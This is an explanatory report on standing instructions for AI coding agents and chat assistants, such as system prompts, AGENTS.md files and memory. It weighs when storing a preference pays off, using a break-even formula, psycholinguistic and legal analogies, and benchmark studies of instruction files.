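# Standing instructions for AI systems: paying the cost of specification once through system prompts, project files and memory

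## Why people repeat themselves to AI systems, and what a standing instruction changes

A standing instruction is stored outside any single request, so that an AI system applies it to later tasks without the person repeating it. It may be a line on a settings page, a text file in a software project, a block of text that a developer places before every conversation, or a preference that an assistant extracted from earlier chats. People store instructions because it takes time and attention to say what they want and to correct whatever they left unsaid. This effort is the specification cost of a task, and storing the instruction spreads it over many tasks. Most of the measurements come from coding agents (language models that read and edit files and run commands to complete programming tasks) and from the memory of chat assistants, so some findings may not carry over to other kinds of work.

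Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *TellOnce*, examined 32 very long transcripts of one person's work with coding agents, covering about two months of daily use. They extracted 142 cases that paired a correction from the user with agent behaviour that violated it. They paraphrase one correction as: "You left debug files again. Clean them before stopping." The "again" is typical, since they built their test tasks only from complaints that recurred. The stored version of this correction is a one-line instruction to remove temporary or debug files before stopping.

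To test how much the stored preferences helped, they gave six models 19 tasks from the same user's history and deleted the relevant preference from each prompt. The models satisfied 31.6% of the applicable preferences with nothing stored and 55.0% when given the user's full list of rules. That is a large gain for text the user no longer has to retype, but the models still violated nearly half of the preferences. Both figures come from one user and from preferences that had already caused trouble, so the difference between them is more informative than either figure alone.

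Some knowledge is unavailable to an AI system unless somebody records it. *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents* (2026) describes a small test project with two interchangeable login modules, where nothing in the code showed which one the team had approved. When a first session recorded the decision, the rate at which a second session repeated the mistake of using the unapproved module fell from 1.00 to 0.00, both for a frontier model and for Haiku, a weaker one. The experiment used only five repetitions and a deliberately clean case. Agents guessing between two equal options should have been right about half the time, so presumably they all leaned towards the same wrong module. Whatever the sample size, a stronger model can't work out a team decision that left no trace in the files it reads.

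### Where the effort goes

The work of specifying a preference has four parts: noticing it, putting it into words, typing it, and correcting the result when the preference was left out.

People often notice their preferences late. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* that developers rarely give an agent a complete specification at the start, but refine the request turn by turn and often change direction once they see what the agent has produced. The person with the debug files may not have thought of "clean up after yourself" as a preference until an agent first failed to do it.

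Putting the preference into words is a separate job. Someone who finds an answer irritating still has to work out whether it was too long, too cautious or in the wrong format, and then find wording that would prevent the same fault in a different task. Typing is usually the easiest part; the complaint about debug files, for example, is nine words long.

Correction tends to take up much of the user's time, because it means reading the output, finding the fault, explaining it, waiting and then reading again. Tang and colleagues give the example of a developer who asked for pagination and meant page-by-page navigation. The agent built infinite scroll, a reasonable reading of an underspecified request, and somebody then had to undo it. Agents seldom prevent such mistakes by asking first. In *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), a collection of almost 18,000 logged coding sessions,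 users of the agent Claude Code pushed back after roughly 46% of their prompts, while the agent stopped to ask for clarification in about 3% of turns. These users are open-source developers who chose to publish their logs, so they are probably early adopters and may be fussier than most. The 46% also includes reports that the code did not work, which no statement of preference would have prevented.

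The best available evidence on how much of this friction a standing instruction could remove comes from Tang and colleagues, who studied 20,574 sessions (some of them also in SWE-chat) and 16,118 episodes in which a developer visibly objected to what the agent had done. In 90.50% of the episodes, the damage was limited to the developer's effort and trust. An underspecified instruction was a cause in 15.36%, and the loss of earlier context in another 4.30%. The largest identified cause, at 36.49%, was an agent failing to follow an instruction it had clearly received. A stored instruction can fill a gap in a request, but it is much less clear that it helps when the agent ignored an instruction it already had. These shares are rough, because a language model assigned the causes and agreed with human experts only 72% of the time. They also exclude problems that developers fixed by hand without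 objecting.

These episodes tend to recur across sessions. The probability that a session contained at least one was 0.519 if the previous session in the same project had one, and 0.336 otherwise. Unrecorded preferences would produce this pattern, but so would a difficult codebase or an exacting developer, and the logs aren't enough to tell these causes apart.

*MemoSync* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 12 developers who regularly use coding agents on several projects. Five of them began new sessions either by having the agent write a handoff document or by explaining the project again themselves. One described the repeated explaining as effortful, and another complained that handoff documents "dump everything in there". After some days away from a project, the developers also forgot exactly what they had agreed with the agent. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey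 of persistent memory in such systems, describes a similar failure in the agents, which lose conventions between sessions and repeat known mistakes.

### Why people leave things unsaid

Most requests are short because the speaker relies on knowledge the listener already shares, which psychologists of language call common ground. *Grounding in communication* (1991) gives the example of a man who mentions "my dogs" and whose listener has to understand that he means his feet. "Format it the usual way" works with a colleague because it also relies on common ground.

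In *Referring as a collaborative process*, Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs (1986) measured how common ground builds up. They seated two students on either side of an opaque screen, each with the same 12 cards showing abstract figures from the Chinese puzzle game tangram. One student, the director, had the cards in a target order. The other, the matcher, had to reproduce that order from the director's descriptions, and the two could talk as much as they liked. Eight pairs each did this six times, with the cards in a new order each time.

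One director first described a figure as someone ice skating with two arms stuck out in front. By the fourth round, the director called it "the ice skater". Across all the pairs, directors used an average of 41 words per figure in the first round and 8 in the sixth, with the steepest drop between the first and second rounds. Speaking turns fell from 3.7 per figure to about one.

Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs explain the shortening as the partners' attempt to minimise their joint effort. The director proposes a description, the matcher accepts it or asks for more, and once both have accepted a description they can reuse it in a shorter form. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs also cite earlier work in which speakers shortened their descriptions only when the listener could answer back. Descriptions could also get shorter because few cards remain late in a round and a hint will do, but that effect should have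 been equally strong in the first and sixth rounds. Descriptions shrank by 4.6 words for each position along the row in the first round and by only 0.4 in the sixth.

In *Coordinating Beliefs in Conversation*, Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark (1992) tested what happens when the listener changes. Directors completed six rounds with one matcher and then started again with a second, who had spent those six rounds in one of four situations. There were eight groups of students in each situation.

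| What the second matcher had done before | Words per figure, last round with first matcher | Words per figure, first round with second matcher |
|---|---|---|
| Sat beside the director as a silent participant | 8.81 | 15.42 |
| Watched and listened by video from another room | 11.25 | 22.59 |
| Overheard the talk without seeing the figures | 9.76 | 45.51 |
| Done an unrelated task elsewhere | 8.24 | 30.43 |

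A model without stored history, like the matcher in the bottom row, starts every session at the first round, no matter how many rounds the user has already been through.

The user does not start quite from scratch, though. In the bottom-row groups, the first round took 304 seconds with the first matcher and 196 seconds with the second. The directors had probably already worked out how to describe each figure, and only had to say it and sort out misunderstandings. Something similar should hold for the person with the debug files, who by the fifth session has already noticed the preference and found the words for it, and now only has to do the typing and correcting.

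A director who gets a new human partner can see that the partner is new and goes back to longer descriptions. An assistant looks the same every day, with the same name and text box, so a user may well keep using yesterday's short forms. This difference probably makes things worse. Users do rebuild some of the context. Across 11,579 programming sessions, *Programming by Chat* (2026) found that developers set out scope and constraints at the beginning and supplied less context as the session went on. Without storage, they have to repeat that opening work in every session.

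### The four carriers

A language model works only from what it learned in training and the text in its context window, the limited amount of text it can take in at once. By default it keeps nothing from one session to the next. *Beyond the Prompt* (Jiang and Nam, 2026) explains that this is why developers write rule files. The agent software, the program around the model, assembles the model's input, runs its tools and manages the context window. To apply a stored instruction, this software usually puts the same text back into the window each time, without changing the model, so the person doesn't have to repeat it. Four kinds of stored text are used this way.

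The system prompt is text that a developer places before every conversation users of a product have with a model. Users usually can't see it, and developers change it without notice. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) compared the built-in instructions in 1,886 releases of five coding agents and found that the makers revised them from release to release, often without documenting the reasons. Anything a user stores is therefore added to a system prompt that may have changed recently.

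Custom instructions are text that a user enters once in an assistant's settings and can later read and edit. The software adds them to all of that user's conversations with the assistant, but not to a colleague's. They suit personal preferences that apply across tasks, such as using metric units.

A project instruction file is stored with a project, under a name such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, and a coding agent loads it when it starts work on the project. Anyone who can edit the project can write the file, and everyone with access to the project can read it. It applies to work on that project, whoever runs the agent. Jiang and Nam, who studied 401 public projects with rule files for the code editor Cursor, quote a typical line, "Always use Tailwind for styling" (Tailwind is a toolkit for web page design).

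User memory consists of facts and preferences that an assistant extracts from past conversations and supplies to later ones. The user doesn't even have to decide to store something, but has less control over what is stored. Zhang and colleagues make this trade-off one of their main complaints about automatic memory in coding tools. The memory applies to all of that user's later conversations, or only to those the software selects as relevant.

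Project files are the easiest of the four to count, because many of them are public. In *Configuring Agentic AI Coding Tools*, Galster, Mohsenimofidi and colleagues (2026) scanned 32,564 GitHub repositories in February 2026, after filtering out dormant projects, personal experiments and the like. They found project instruction files in only 2,586 of them, or about 7.9%. CLAUDE.md appeared in 1,187 repositories, AGENTS.md in 1,021 and the equivalent files for GitHub Copilot in 930, with some repositories holding more than one kind. Adoption was still climbing at the time, so the share is probably higher by now. The sample contains only open-source projects begun before 2024, so the figure doesn't cover company code, and it misses any files that developers keep private.

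Storing an instruction also creates problems that a one-time request doesn't have. A user who once asked for short answers may now want a long one, and the model has to follow either the stored rule or the new request. A project may switch to a different toolkit while its instruction file still names the old one. In a long session, the agent software may replace the earlier conversation with a summary that omits the rule, while the user assumes it still applies.

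## Deciding whether an instruction is worth keeping

Because of these problems, storing a recurring preference isn't always the best way to handle it. A user can also state it in every request where it applies, or correct the result when it comes out wrong. The person with the debug files could add "and remove any debug files" to each request, complain whenever files turn up, or write the rule down once.

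Stating a preference each time takes a little effort whenever it applies, even when the agent would have cleaned up anyway, and works only if the user remembers. Correcting the agent afterwards takes no effort when it happens to get it right, and needs no foresight, which suits people who discover their preferences by seeing them violated, but each failure is more trouble than stating the preference would have been. Storing the preference takes most of the effort at the start and adds a little overhead to every later session, even those in which the preference never comes up.

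Some requirements can be kept or discarded without any calculation. Zhou and colleagues contrast "for this refactor only, add no dependencies" with "in this project, do not add new dependencies" (a dependency is outside code that a project relies on). The first constraint ends with the refactor, so storing it could only cause trouble later.

### The break-even formula

Suppose the user currently corrects the agent after it makes a mistake. Let p be the share of sessions in which the matter arises, and b the compliance rate without an instruction, meaning the share of those sessions in which the agent does what the user wants anyway. Let s be the number of minutes one correction takes. The agent gets the matter wrong in p(1 − b) of all sessions, so the user spends an average of p(1 − b)s minutes per session on corrections.

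A stored instruction changes the compliance rate from b to q, which brings the average cost of corrections to p(1 − q)s. It also adds a running cost r, which falls on every session. This covers loading the text into the context window, keeping it up to date, and the time lost when the agent applies it where it doesn't belong. Subtracting the cost with the instruction from the cost without it gives:

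Saving per session = p(1 − b)s − [p(1 − q)s + r] = p(q − b)s − r

Writing the instruction costs W minutes once. Spreading that cost over later sessions is called amortization, and it is complete after this many:

Sessions to break even = W / [p(q − b)s − r]

If the saving is zero or negative, it will never make up for W. W includes typing the instruction, finding wording that will work in other tasks, deciding where to put it and perhaps trying it out.

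The compliance rate with the instruction matters only in how far it differs from b, the rate without it. An instruction that an agent follows 95% of the time is almost worthless if the agent would have done the same thing 93% of the time without it.

This worked example uses W = 10 minutes, p = 0.3, s = 3 minutes and r = 0.08 minutes, or about five seconds a session. The value of b is the 31.6% that Zhou and colleagues measured with nothing stored. The first three values of q below also come from their diagnostic, and the last is hypothetical.

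| How the preference reaches the agent | q | Saving per session | Sessions to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| As a rule, with automatic checks while the agent works | 0.701 | 16.0 seconds | about 38 |
| In a full list of written rules | 0.550 | 7.8 seconds | about 77 |
| Through Mem0, a system that retrieves stored memories | 0.425 | 1.1 seconds | over 550 |
| Hypothetical weaker method | 0.400 | −0.3 seconds | never |

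At q = 0.550, the user would make an average of 15.8 corrections in 77 sessions without the instruction and 10.4 with it. Avoiding those 5.4 corrections saves about 16 minutes, which offsets the 10 minutes spent writing the instruction and the 6 minutes spent on it over the 77 sessions. With one session per working day, breaking even takes about 15 weeks, and the instruction has to stay correct throughout.

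The small drop from 0.425 to 0.400 is enough to make the instruction not worth keeping. With these values, the running cost alone cancels a gain in compliance of r/(ps), or nearly nine percentage points. If the gain is smaller than that, the instruction is a net loss however long the user waits.

The table holds W and r fixed to show the effect of q, which is unfair to some of the methods. A memory system writes its own entries, so the user's W may be close to zero. If the user spends one minute reviewing an entry, Mem0 breaks even after about 55 sessions. Automatic checks take work to set up and run, but setup could take 20 minutes and they would still break even after around 77 sessions, provided they didn't raise the running cost. A user who has just typed a correction has already done most of the wording and might store it in a minute. At q = 0.550, storing it would break even after eight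 sessions.

### How far to trust the numbers

Only b and q were measured, using 29 checks drawn from one user's recurring complaints. The other four values are assumptions that readers should replace.

Recurring complaints leave out the preferences that an agent gets right without help, so b would probably be higher for a preference picked at random, and an instruction would be worth less. This selection matters less in practice because people usually think about storing a preference when they are typing the same complaint again. But someone who writes 40 rules in advance for an agent they have never used shouldn't use b = 0.316.

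Few users know their own p or b, but they can see how often they make corrections, which is p(1 − b), or about one session in five in the example. The instruction removes (q − b)/(1 − b) of those corrections, about a third for the written list and somewhat over half with automatic checks. A user who has made the same three-minute correction four times in the last 20 sessions is therefore close to the example, and can expect a written rule to prevent one or two of the next four.

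The result is quite sensitive to the assumed values. With q = 0.550 and everything else unchanged, the instruction never saves time overall if the matter arises in fewer than about 11% of sessions, or if a correction takes less than about 70 seconds. The ongoing time an instruction takes, r, is also easy to underestimate. One misapplication per 100 sessions that wastes eight minutes uses up the whole allowance for r, before counting any upkeep. An outdated instruction can do more harm by pushing q below b.

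A long list of rules might also distract the agent from the ones that apply, though the effect seems small for short lists. In the same diagnostic, giving agents only the relevant rules worked no better than giving them all 29.

Rare but serious mistakes can also justify an instruction. If a mistake would lose five hours of work and could occur in one session in 100, ps is 3 minutes, compared with 0.9 minutes in the example, and the written rule breaks even after about 16 sessions. But a rule that agents follow 55% of the time is poor protection against such a loss, so a permission setting that blocks the action would be better where one exists.

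### Storing compared with saying it each time

The formula so far compares storing a preference with correcting the agent afterwards. Storing saves much less when compared with stating the preference in every relevant request. If the agent follows stated and stored preferences equally often, both methods leave the same number of corrections, and storing saves only the typing. If typing takes t minutes per request, storing saves pt − r minutes per session. In the example, this is positive only if typing takes more than 16 seconds. Most one-line preferences take less time than that to type, so a user who never forgot to state them would gain nothing by storing them.

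Users sometimes forget to type an instruction. If typing it takes 15 seconds and the user remembers half the time, storing it breaks even after about 159 sessions, compared with 77 for a user who never gives it in advance. Much of the value of a short stored instruction therefore comes from not having to remember it.

Storing an instruction is easier to justify when it is long. If a developer spends five minutes explaining the project at the start of every session, a file that takes ten minutes to write saves time by the third session, even if the agent follows it no better than the spoken explanation. This assumes that agents follow the two equally well, which remains an open question. Zhou and colleagues removed the preference from every request, so their diagnostic doesn't compare a stored rule with one in the request itself. If agents follow rules in the request more closely, the case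 for storing them is weaker.

### When it pays to settle details in advance

Legislators also choose between settling a matter beforehand and dealing with it case by case, which Kaplow (1992) treats as an economic choice in *Rules Versus Standards*. A rule, such as a speed limit of 55 miles per hour, fixes the content of the law before anyone acts. A standard, such as a ban on driving at an excessive speed, leaves a court to decide afterwards what was excessive.

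Rules take more work to create, because someone has to decide on the right limit before any case has come up. Standards take more work to use, because each driver has to guess what a court would think, and the court has to decide what the standard requires when it judges the case. Which is better therefore depends on how often the conduct occurs. The legislature does the extra work of writing a rule once, and the rule then saves work for every driver and in every case. For conduct that hardly ever occurs, a standard avoids the work of settling details that nobody will need.

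This is close to the break-even formula, with the effort of drafting as W and the effort of settling each later case as s. A stored instruction is like a rule, and correcting an agent's work is like applying a standard.

Kaplow's argument also implies that p should count only the cases a rule applies to, because cases have to be similar as well as frequent for the rule to be worth writing. A user may ask for summaries every day, but if the right length depends on the reader and the occasion, each detailed rule about summaries applies to only a few of them. For the rule "summaries for the finance team fit on one page", p is the share of sessions that involve the finance team.

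*General Characteristics of Rules* (Kaplow, 2012) distinguishes how much detail a law contains from when somebody supplies that detail. A rule can have many exceptions, and a standard can turn out to be simple once courts apply it, despite the common objection that rules are crude and standards flexible. The same applies to instructions. If "remove temporary files before stopping" deletes a log that the user wanted, the rule lacks an exception, and adding one raises W a little. "Keep the workspace tidy" is a standard. It takes up context in every session, and the user may still have to explain afterwards what counts as tidy.

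Courts have another advantage over chat assistants because their decisions set precedents. Once a court has decided that a certain speed was excessive, later drivers can treat the decision much like a rule. A correction typed into a chat doesn't affect the next session unless a person or memory system stores it. For most preferences, it therefore seems reasonable to correct the first case or two as they arise, and to store the correction once it has recurred. By then the user knows more about what they want and has some evidence about p.

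The analogy is weaker on compliance. Kaplow expects people to follow rules more closely than standards because it is easier to find out what a rule requires. A coding agent can do this with almost no effort once the rule is in its context window, yet the agents in the diagnostic still broke the written rules 45% of the time. Coding agents also rarely ask anyone for guidance, whereas citizens who are unsure about a standard can ask a lawyer before they act. The high rate of violations, even of clear rules, is why q needs its own place in the formula.

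Project instruction files, like laws, apply to many people at once. If ten developers each run one session a day, the team reaches 77 sessions in under two weeks. But the person who writes the file bears all of W and receives only about a tenth of the saving. Counting only their own sessions, they would wait 15 weeks to recover W, so a team that leaves the decision to individuals will probably write down too little.

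### Attention as an investment

Kaplow's legislature has time to compare costs, but a person in the middle of a task has to do it quickly and with poor information. In *First Steps in Programming* (2002), Blackwell proposed a model of how people do this, called attention investment.

Blackwell defines programming as specifying future behaviour instead of acting directly on what one can see. By this definition, setting a video recorder and writing a standing instruction are both programming. Both require people to anticipate situations that aren't in front of them.

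The model measures investment and pay-off in attention, meaning concentration added up over time. The investment is the attention a person spends writing a program, and the pay-off is the attention they save later by not having to concentrate on the task. Risk is the probability that no pay-off comes, or that the program creates extra work. The investment corresponds to W in the break-even formula, and the pay-off corresponds to the corrections avoided. Risk corresponds partly to the chance that the agent ignores the instruction and partly to the misapplications counted in r.

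Blackwell's example is a document with a recurring spelling error. The user can fix each error by hand, which takes moderate effort but carries little risk because they see every change. Search and replace may be much faster, but it may also change text they wanted to keep, or miss errors with a capital letter or a different ending. The user doesn't know at first how often the error occurs, so they look over the text or check its length before choosing, and fix the errors by hand if the document is short.

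Blackwell simulated this choice on a computer. In his simulation, possible actions compete for a single focus of attention, and the one with the best expected return is carried out next. He reports that it reproduced a range of behaviour observed in users but gives no figures, so the model is better treated as a way of organising the problem than as a tested prediction.

Blackwell also counts the time spent deciding, which the break-even formula leaves out, because estimating p and s takes attention too. In the worked example, five minutes of deliberation raises the total time invested from 10 minutes to 15 and the break-even point from 77 sessions to 115. The calculation is hardly worth doing for a one-line preference, and it is sensible to store one on the second or third complaint instead. It makes more sense for a long file that a whole team will load every day.

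Under this model, a person can also reasonably refuse to store anything, because people estimate pay-off and risk from experience. Blackwell describes somebody who stays up late to press "record" because they don't trust the timer or can't be bothered to learn how it works. Similarly, a user who has watched an agent ignore three stored rules will assume, perhaps correctly, a low q for the fourth.

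Search and replace does the same thing every time, so a user can test it once and then rely on it. A standing instruction may fail in any session, which limits its benefit more than the formula shows. In Blackwell's model, the user gains by no longer thinking about the automated task, but with q = 0.550 the person with the debug files still has to look for them at the end of each session. The formula leaves out this checking because it takes the same effort with or without the instruction. The user can stop checking only when q is close to 1, and the instruction then saves more than the formula shows.

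Getting started, by contrast, takes less effort with an AI system. Video recorder timers and macros had their own notations, which people had to learn before they could save any time, whereas an instruction to an AI system is a sentence in the user's own language. W is therefore much smaller than in most of Blackwell's cases, although a sentence can be ambiguous without ever producing an error message.

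### Why people store less than they should

Blackwell's users weigh effort against benefits, even if unconsciously. In *Paradox of the Active User* (1987), Carroll and Rosson gave a less flattering account, based on studies of people learning office software. New users skipped the manual and went straight to their work. Experienced users kept using the procedures they knew, even when the software offered faster ones. Both groups would have saved time overall by stopping to learn.

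Carroll and Rosson trace this to what they call the production bias and the assimilation bias. The production bias is the user's wish to get work done now, which keeps people motivated but leaves them little patience for anything that helps only later. The assimilation bias is the tendency to understand a new tool through a familiar one, as when people expect a word processor to behave like a typewriter. The same habits let people learn by doing, so Carroll and Rosson did not regard either bias as a simple defect that better design could remove.

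Both biases apply to standing instructions. Users notice the need for an instruction in the middle of a task, when the agent has just done something wrong. Opening a settings page or an instruction file wouldn't move the task forward, so they just correct the mistake, and correct it again the following week. Assimilation probably makes this worse. Someone who tells a colleague to stop leaving debug files around can expect the colleague to remember, and a chat assistant seems enough like a colleague that the user may expect the same of it.

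It is hard to tell how much people underinvest in instruction files. Galster and colleagues found them in about 7.9% of the public repositories they scanned, a low share that Carroll and Rosson's account would predict. But the share would also be low if many of those projects don't use coding agents, or if their developers have correctly judged that a file wouldn't be worth the effort.

The 1987 account fits less well when the software does the work of storing an instruction. Users can now tell many assistants to remember something without leaving the conversation, which takes nearly as little effort as making a correction. Automatic memory doesn't even require a decision. This makes it easier for a user or a memory system to make the opposite mistake of accumulating many entries that take almost no effort to create but never help enough to justify the ongoing burden of keeping them.

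### If the model can infer the preference

All these arguments depend on the agent not working out the preference by itself. If a model could infer it from examples, b would be high and the instruction would be worth very little. With b = 0.9, even an instruction that agents always followed would save only 0.01 minutes per session in the worked example, so it would take 1,000 sessions to recover the time spent on it.

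There is little reason to write down a preference that an agent can pick up from the project itself. If every file uses the same indentation, an agent that reads a few of them can copy it. It can't do that with a choice the team never recorded, such as which of two login modules to use.

The main experiments in the paper by Zhou and colleagues provide indirect evidence on this. Agents were given travel-planning tasks for simulated users with particular preferences. With no memory of earlier tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 93.3 on the planning itself and the weaker GPT-5.6 Luna scored 57.5, but they violated preferences at almost the same rate, 56.2% and 56.5%. Sol's stronger planning didn't help it infer preferences the user hadn't stated. On a second benchmark, ClawArena, both models violated preferences in almost every round without memory. The results also show how much b depends on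 the preferences in question, so the 0.316 in the worked example shouldn't be generalized far.

However, those agents had no examples to learn from, and the objection is about models that do. When PGMem, a memory system, gave Sol its records of earlier travel tasks, violations fell to 15.6%, compared with 36.5% for Luna. So a stronger model may well make better use of a user's history. But on ClawArena, Sol did slightly worse than Luna with the same system. The history also included explicit corrections, so the models didn't have to infer everything from behaviour.

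Even if inference from examples becomes very good, the agent software still has to store past work, or something derived from it, and supply it again, so the examples become a stored instruction in another form. W falls to nearly nothing, but r probably rises, because examples take up more room than a sentence and can support several rules at once. Three short answers to three simple questions fit both "be brief" and "be brief when the question is simple". A written rule can make clear which is meant in a few words, and the user can read it to check that it is right.

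The objection is most useful as a reason to recheck b from time to time, especially after a change of model. The direct way is to remove the instruction for a while and see what the agent does. With p = 0.3, ten sessions without it would give about three relevant cases. That is enough to notice that an agent always fails, but too few to distinguish b = 0.3 from b = 0.6.

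## What project instruction files have been found to save and cost

Several research groups have run this kind of removal test on whole project instruction files, giving coding agents the same tasks with and without a file. The results matter to many projects. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026) found a file named AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md in 26.3% of 22,854 popular, active repositories. Galster and colleagues' figure of 7.9% came from a different sample, so the difference doesn't measure growth.

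### Whether agents solve more tasks

Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, ran the largest comparison, with four pairings of agent software and model. They used 300 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, a benchmark built from issues reported in 11 popular Python projects. None of these projects had an instruction file, so each agent worked either without one or with one it had generated using the command its maker recommends. They also built a benchmark, CTXBENCH, from 138 tasks in 12 less popular projects whose developers had added an instruction file. On those tasks, they also tested each agent with the developers' file. An agent solved a task if its code passed every test.

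On SWE-bench Lite, generated files lowered the average success rate by 0.5 percentage points (p = 0.87). The success rates on CTXBENCH were:

| Agent software and model | No file | Generated file | Developers' file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.5 | 73.2% | 65.2% | 70.3% |
| Codex, GPT-5.2 | 65.2% | 68.1% | 68.1% |
| Codex, GPT-5.1 mini | 54.3% | 50.7% | 55.8% |
| Qwen Code, Qwen3-30B-Coder | 45.7% | 47.1% | 53.6% |
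| Average | 59.6% | 57.8% | 62.0% |

Success fell by about two points with generated files (p = 0.37) and rose by 2.4 with developers' files (p = 0.21). A p-value of 0.21 means that a difference at least this large would appear about one time in five even if the files had no effect. The evidence for a difference is stronger for the 4.2-point gap between developers' and generated files (p = 0.038), but this is one of four comparisons, and it would not be statistically significant under a stricter threshold that accounted for all four.

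Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, also varied how the agent received the information. Claude Code and Codex tried to recreate real changes to three Python projects under three conditions: no context, the full file in every session, or a set of topic pages that the agent could look up when needed. With three repeats of each, there were 288 scored runs. Claude Code had 45 runs per condition and passed 24 without context, 25 with the full file and 25 with the topic pages. Codex had 51 runs per condition and passed 30, 29 and 27, respectively.

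These differences are no larger than chance would produce, but the experiment was too small to rule out a useful effect. Khatri's simulation suggests that the experiment would have missed a true difference of 30 points 43% of the time, and that detecting a 10-point difference reliably would take 120 to 200 tasks. The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of selective loading, because for two of the projects the topic pages held roughly 10 and 18 times as many words as the file.

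*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that a null result can mean a small average effect, gains and losses that cancel out, or an experiment that couldn't detect the effect. The third explanation clearly applies to Khatri. The larger study makes an average gain of ten points from developers' files look unlikely, but a gain of two or three would fit its data well.

### Running time and money

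There is much stronger evidence that instruction files add steps and cost than that they change the success rate. In the experiments by Gloaguen and colleagues, generated files added an average of 2.45 steps per task on SWE-bench Lite and 3.92 on CTXBENCH, where a step is one action such as running a command or editing a file. They also raised the cost of running the model by 20% and 23%, respectively. Files written by developers added 3.34 steps and raised the cost by about 19%. All the increases were statistically significant.

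The agents ran more tests, searched more and read more, largely because they followed the files. They used uv, a tool for managing Python projects, 1.6 times per task when a file mentioned it and less than 0.01 times when none did. GPT-5.2 also produced about 20% more reasoning text with developer-written files. GPT-5.1 mini wasted some work by searching for the instruction file, and sometimes reading it several times, when the text was already in its context window.

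The developers' files added between 1 and 16 cents to the cost of each task. For someone whose time is worth $60 an hour, 16 cents is about ten seconds. That would be a lot to pay for a one-line preference, but a file can hold dozens of instructions, and preventing one three-minute correction would pay for 18 tasks at 16 cents each.

Lulla, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files*, found instead that the files saved time. They had Codex recreate 124 small pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code) from 10 projects, with and without the project's AGENTS.md. With the file, the median running time fell 28.6%, from 98.6 seconds to 70.3. The median amount of text the model wrote fell 16.6%, although the total it read and wrote barely changed. They did not score whether the code was correct, and inspected 50 of the results only to check that the agent had made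 a real attempt at the task.

One of Khatri's projects shows how a file can save time. The project's instructions include a warning that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes. Without any context, Claude Code ran the full suite an average of 3.67 times per attempt and took about 45 minutes. With the file in every session, it ran the suite 2.44 times and took about 34 minutes. The comparison covers only five tasks, and Khatri noticed the pattern after the fact. Codex showed no such saving, and on another project, with a fast test suite, Claude Code took slightly longer with context than without.

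### Testing the file before using it

*Probe-and-Refine Tuning of Repository Guidance for Coding Agents* (Shepard and Albrecht, 2026) reports the clearest gain in success. The researchers started with a generated file that combined a summary of the project's structure with general advice. A model then invented ten bug-fixing tasks, attempted each one using the current file, judged the attempts, and proposed edits to the file when an attempt fell short. After three to five rounds of this, the file was still no longer than 3,000 characters.

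They tested the resulting files on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked version of the benchmark, using a small open model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. The model solved 25.5% of the tasks without a file, 28.3% with the starting file and 33.0% with the refined one. Each figure is an average of four full runs, and the refined file's advantage over both alternatives is very unlikely to be chance (p < 0.001).

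Almost all of the gain came from the agent producing a usable change more often, in 56.2% of tasks compared with 41.7% without a file. Usable changes were correct about 59% of the time in all three conditions. Shepard and Albrecht suspect the refined file mostly helped the agent find the right part of the code. They didn't test this directly, and the refined files were 63% longer than the starting ones, so length may also have contributed.

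The repeated runs also show that these benchmarks can be noisy. The share of tasks solved without a file ranged from 22.8% to 27.8% across runs with identical settings. That range is twice the average gain that Gloaguen and colleagues measured for developers' files, and their agents attempted each task only once per condition. Averaging over four agents removes some of the noise, but single rows in the table above are weak evidence.

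### Why the results disagree

The studies disagree partly because they measure different outcomes. A file could make an agent faster without making its code correct more often, so a shorter running time in one study is consistent with an unchanged success rate in another.

The findings on how much work the agent does are harder to reconcile. Lulla and colleagues suggest that their agent saved time because the file described the project's layout and reduced exploration. Gloaguen and colleagues recorded more exploration with a file, and their agents generally didn't reach the relevant code any sooner. The choice of model probably isn't the reason, since both groups ran Codex with versions of GPT-5.2. Task size doesn't explain it well either, since Lulla and colleagues capped changes at 100 lines and five files, and the changes in CTXBENCH averaged 119 lines and 2.5 files. Differences between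 the files may explain it, though nobody has tested this. Lulla and colleagues kept only projects whose file covered conventions, architecture and a project description.

Khatri proposes that an instruction file can only make a visible difference on borderline tasks, which an agent sometimes solves and sometimes fails, and that these tasks differ between agents. Of the 15 tasks that both agents attempted, six were borderline for exactly one of them. That is a good reason to choose test tasks separately for each agent. The proposal is weaker as an explanation of the earlier disagreement, because Khatri says Gloaguen and colleagues tested only Claude models, when three of their four pairings used other models.

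Models can react differently to the same text. When Shepard and Albrecht gave the file they had refined for Qwen to Nemotron, a small model from Nvidia, it solved 13.2% of the tasks, compared with 28.4% without any file. Nemotron tended to write out what it would do instead of running commands. With its own starting file, Nemotron solved 24.6%, but that figure comes from a single run and the drop is within the noise. Both models are much weaker than those most developers use, so a team that shares one file among several frontier agents shouldn't expect so large a drop, but it does have a reason to try the file with each agent.

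The effect of an instruction file also depends on how many steps the agent may take. With a limit of 50 steps, Qwen solved 23.4% of the tasks with the refined file and 27.6% with none. The file included advice to reproduce a bug and trace its cause before fixing it, and the agent often ran out of steps before reaching the fix. With 100 steps or more, Qwen solved more tasks with the refined file than without one.

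Instruction files also overlap with a project's existing documentation. Gloaguen and colleagues tested this by generating the instruction files and then deleting the project's other documentation. With the documentation gone, the generated files raised success by 2.7 points on average and did better than the developers' files. This fits their view that a generated file mostly repeats what the agent could read anyway. But the model wrote these files while the documentation was still there to copy from, so a generated file might not help as much in a project that never had any.

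Who wrote the file also matters, because a model working from the repository can only record what it finds there, whereas a developer can add decisions the code doesn't show, such as which of two login modules to use. *Toward an Evidence-Based Template for Agent Instruction Files* (2026) compared 278 passages generated by GPT-4o-mini with what the developers had written on the same subjects. Of these, 54 preserved the developers' intent completely, 170 preserved part of it, and 54 left it out. GPT-4o-mini is old, but a better model may not solve the problem. When Gloaguen and colleagues gave two weaker agents files written by stronger models, success rose by about two points on one benchmark and fell by three on the other. Shepard and Albrecht's machine-written files, however, improved results once the model had learned from failed attempts.

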